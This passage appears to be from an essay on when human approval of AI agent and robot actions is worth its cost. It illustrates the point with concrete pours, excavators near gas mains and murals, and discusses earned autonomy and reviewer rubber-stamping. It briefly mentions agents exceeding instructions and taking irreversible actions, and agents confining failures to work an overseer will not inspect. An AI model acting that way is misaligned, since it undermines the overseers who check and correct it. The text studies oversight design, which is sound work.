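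If software has already checked the design, *p* and *q* should cover only the errors that remain. A reviewer who repeats the software's check adds little, judging by the 5 percent figure from Anthropic's experiment. An engineer who reviews a frame after a solver has passed it should concentrate on what the solver cannot check, such as whether the loads are right.

### When an action becomes irreversible

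The loss *L* usually grows with time. A crew can remove wet concrete from a column form soon after the pour, but a week later they have to break it out. A publisher can delete an image in the first minute, before anyone has copied it. Approval is most useful just before an action becomes much harder to undo.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) similarly argues that in software, human checks belong at the irreversible step, because people trust plausible plans too readily. It found human approval in 36 percent of the agent workflows it surveyed, mostly before actions that were destructive, affected live systems, involved money or reached outside the organisation.

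Some evidence supports reviewing plans too. ITmedia reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it submits for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users may think harder about plans, although many of the rejections could reflect a change of mind rather than a detected error. For a concrete pour, an engineer could approve the drawings first and then inspect the reinforcing steel in its formwork just before the concrete arrives. The inspection would catch a bar the crew had left out, which the drawings would not show.

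Agent designers do not always agree on which actions are reversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lets an agent take safe actions freely, requires it to notify the user of recoverable ones, and makes it wait for approval before irreversible or high-stakes ones. It counts sending an email as recoverable, but Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. An email that moves a meeting is easy to correct, but one that tells a fabricator to start cutting steel may not be. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by their impact as well as their reversibility. It warns that very coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

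### Five cases

The table applies the test to five actions, using invented figures. The loss for the gas main covers only property and disruption.

| Action | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Loss nobody could undo | Approval saves | Review costs | Does approval pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushstroke on a digital canvas | 20% | 90% | 5p | 1p | 4p | No |
| Beam size in a draft | 10% | 70% | £5 | 35p | £20 | No |
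| Image posted in public | 2% | 50% | £5,000 | £50 | £15 | Yes |
| Paint on a protected wall | 5% | 60% | £20,000 | £600 | £200 | Yes |
| Digging near a gas main | 0.5% | 60% | £2,000,000 | £6,000 | £800 | Yes |

A bad brushstroke wastes only the few seconds it takes to undo. Even if the artist disliked half the strokes, approving each one in advance would save about 2p per stroke.

The answer for the beam changes when the draft leaves the office. Suppose a solver has by then reduced the chance of an error to 1 percent, but a wrong beam would waste £15,000 once the fabricator has cut the steel. The same £20 review would then save £105 on average.

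When an image is public, the person it shows may bear much of the loss. A publisher who counted only its own likely loss of, say, £500 would value approval at £5 and skip the £15 review. The test works only if *L* includes other people's losses, and the firm applying it has an incentive to leave them out.

On a screen, a reviewer can check the design for a protected wall, such as the side of a listed building, but can't see how far the paint will soak into the old stone. It would be better for the reviewer to approve the design first, have the robot paint a small test patch in a hidden spot, and approve the rest of the painting only after a conservator has tried to clean the patch off.

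Approval near a gas main can also fail if the site records show the pipe in the wrong place, because a reviewer who relies on them will approve a dangerous trench. If that reduced the chance of catching an error to 5 percent, approval would save only £500, less than its £800 cost. Someone therefore has to locate the pipe on site before the review, for example by digging a trial hole by hand. The excavator would still need to stop automatically if someone walked up to it after the approval.

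### Objections to the test

Many people would object to adding a value for deaths to the £2 million, because a contractor could then skip a review if the value put on a worker's life, multiplied by a small probability of death, came to less than the reviewer's fee. If an action could kill someone and a reviewer could plausibly spot the danger beforehand, the contractor should get approval whatever it costs, and use the test only for other losses. The rule needs a limit, because almost everything on a building site carries some risk of death. If it covered every movement of a bucket, supervisors would soon approve requests without reading them.

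#### Unknown probabilities

Nobody knows the error rate of a new system, so the 1 percent in the example may be badly wrong. But the contractor can calculate the error rate *p* below which approval costs more than it saves. For the pour, this is £500 / (0.7 × £200,000), or about 0.36 percent. The engineer should keep approving pours unless there is good evidence that the error rate is below that level.

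An agent's unpredictability does not excuse a firm that skipped the review either. Blycha and colleagues argue that negligence law requires a firm to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. Published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, so a firm could hardly claim that such harm was unforeseeable. It is less certain how courts will apply this to AI agents.

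#### Small actions that add up

If an excavator removes 50 millimetres of soil beside a foundation, a crew can put it back. After 40 such passes, the trench is 2 metres deep and the foundation may have moved. If each pass were judged separately, none would require approval. The limit should therefore apply to the total depth, for example by making the machine stop for approval when it has dug half a metre within a set distance of the foundation.

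A small mistake can also cascade through a workflow, because agents act quickly and across many systems (Passi and Singh, 2026, *The Oversight Fallacy*). The 0.8 percent figure for irreversible actions has the same weakness as a pass-by-pass test, because Anthropic's researchers could not reconstruct how the individual actions combined.

Reviewing actions as a group can be worthwhile even when checking each one is not. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a building model, each with a 1 percent chance of an error that would cost £40 to correct after the drawings go out. The average loss per change is 40p, so checking each one for £2 would cost more than it saves. But the average loss across all the changes is £400, so a £150 review of the finished model that catches half the errors would save £200, which is more than it costs.

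#### A right to be asked

Some people's approval should be required even if the expected loss is zero. The owner of a wall may refuse a flawless mural because they prefer bare brick, and a person may not want to appear in a flattering picture. The need for their approval does not depend on *q*, because its purpose is not to catch errors. An expert's approval cannot replace theirs, and a robot that has painted a hundred good murals still needs their approval for the next one.

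The owner can consent once to a design, a place and a date, without approving every brushstroke. The system would need fresh consent to change the design, place or date, but not the order of the strokes.

### Earning wider autonomy

The Singapore principle of earned autonomy depends on what counts as proof of reliability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's capability, and proposes "autonomy certificates" to help assess risk. A robotic excavator might be capable of digging beside a gas main but be permitted to dig only in open ground.

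A history of approvals is poor evidence that a type of action is safe, because reviewers may not have been paying attention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that if users always approve a type of action, developers should consider letting the agent take it without asking. But users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous ones. If reviewers have an independent 13.6 percent chance of catching each dangerous action, they have a 23 percent chance (0.864¹⁰) of approving ten in a row.

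A fall in interventions is ambiguous for the same reason. Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude Code could handle more autonomy than people give it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a falling rate of disagreement can mean that reviewers have started to go along with the AI. The higher success rate supports Anthropic's interpretation, but Claude judged which tasks succeeded, so an independent check of the finished work would be more convincing.

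For the concrete pours, the record should count every serious error in the agent's designs, whether an engineer caught it before the pour or an inspector found it afterwards. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb applied earlier to accident records, the contractor would need about 840 designs in a row without a serious error to show that the agent's error rate is below 0.36 percent. If the checks find only 70 percent of errors, the number rises to 1,200. For the gas main, the same calculation gives about 4,500 trenches even if the checks find every error, so approval will probably remain necessary there for a long time.

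These numbers assume that the designs are comparable and that errors occur independently. Results from a thousand simple garages are weak evidence of how the software will perform on a tower. The record should specify the type of work, the site conditions and the software version, and any extra autonomy should apply only within those limits. Software can support such narrow permissions, since *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as something operators can set for each task and tool.

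A contractor can collect part of the record safely by letting the agent make decisions that nobody acts on. An engineer makes the same decisions independently, and the contractor compares the results, as Botto's community plans to do with the software's choice of pictures. When the agent does start to act alone, it should begin with tasks where errors do little harm. Engineers should also keep checking a random sample of its work because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to that work.

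### Narrowing it again

An agent should lose autonomy faster than it gained it. After one serious error, the engineer should resume approvals at once, before anyone has worked out the cause, and the record needed for pours to go ahead without approval rises from 840 designs to about 1,330. The engineer should respond the same way to a near miss if only luck prevented the loss. Approvals should also resume after a software update that could change how the agent designs, because the old record comes from a different system.

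Prior approval should also resume when conditions change, even if the machine has made no mistake. A long record of digging in dry sand doesn't show that an excavator is reliable in wet clay. If a sensor fails, or the engineers who check the random sample start to miss planted errors, the contractor can't tell whether the machine is still reliable.

Some limits on an AI system's freedom to act can take effect automatically. Help Net Security reports that Claude Code returns to manual approvals if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and the agent cannot make progress. This is sensible because repeated blocks suggest that something is wrong. But a person then makes the decisions, and in Anthropic's own experiment, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. On a building site, a machine that reaches a similar limit should move to a safe position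 and wait until an engineer has had time to look at the work.
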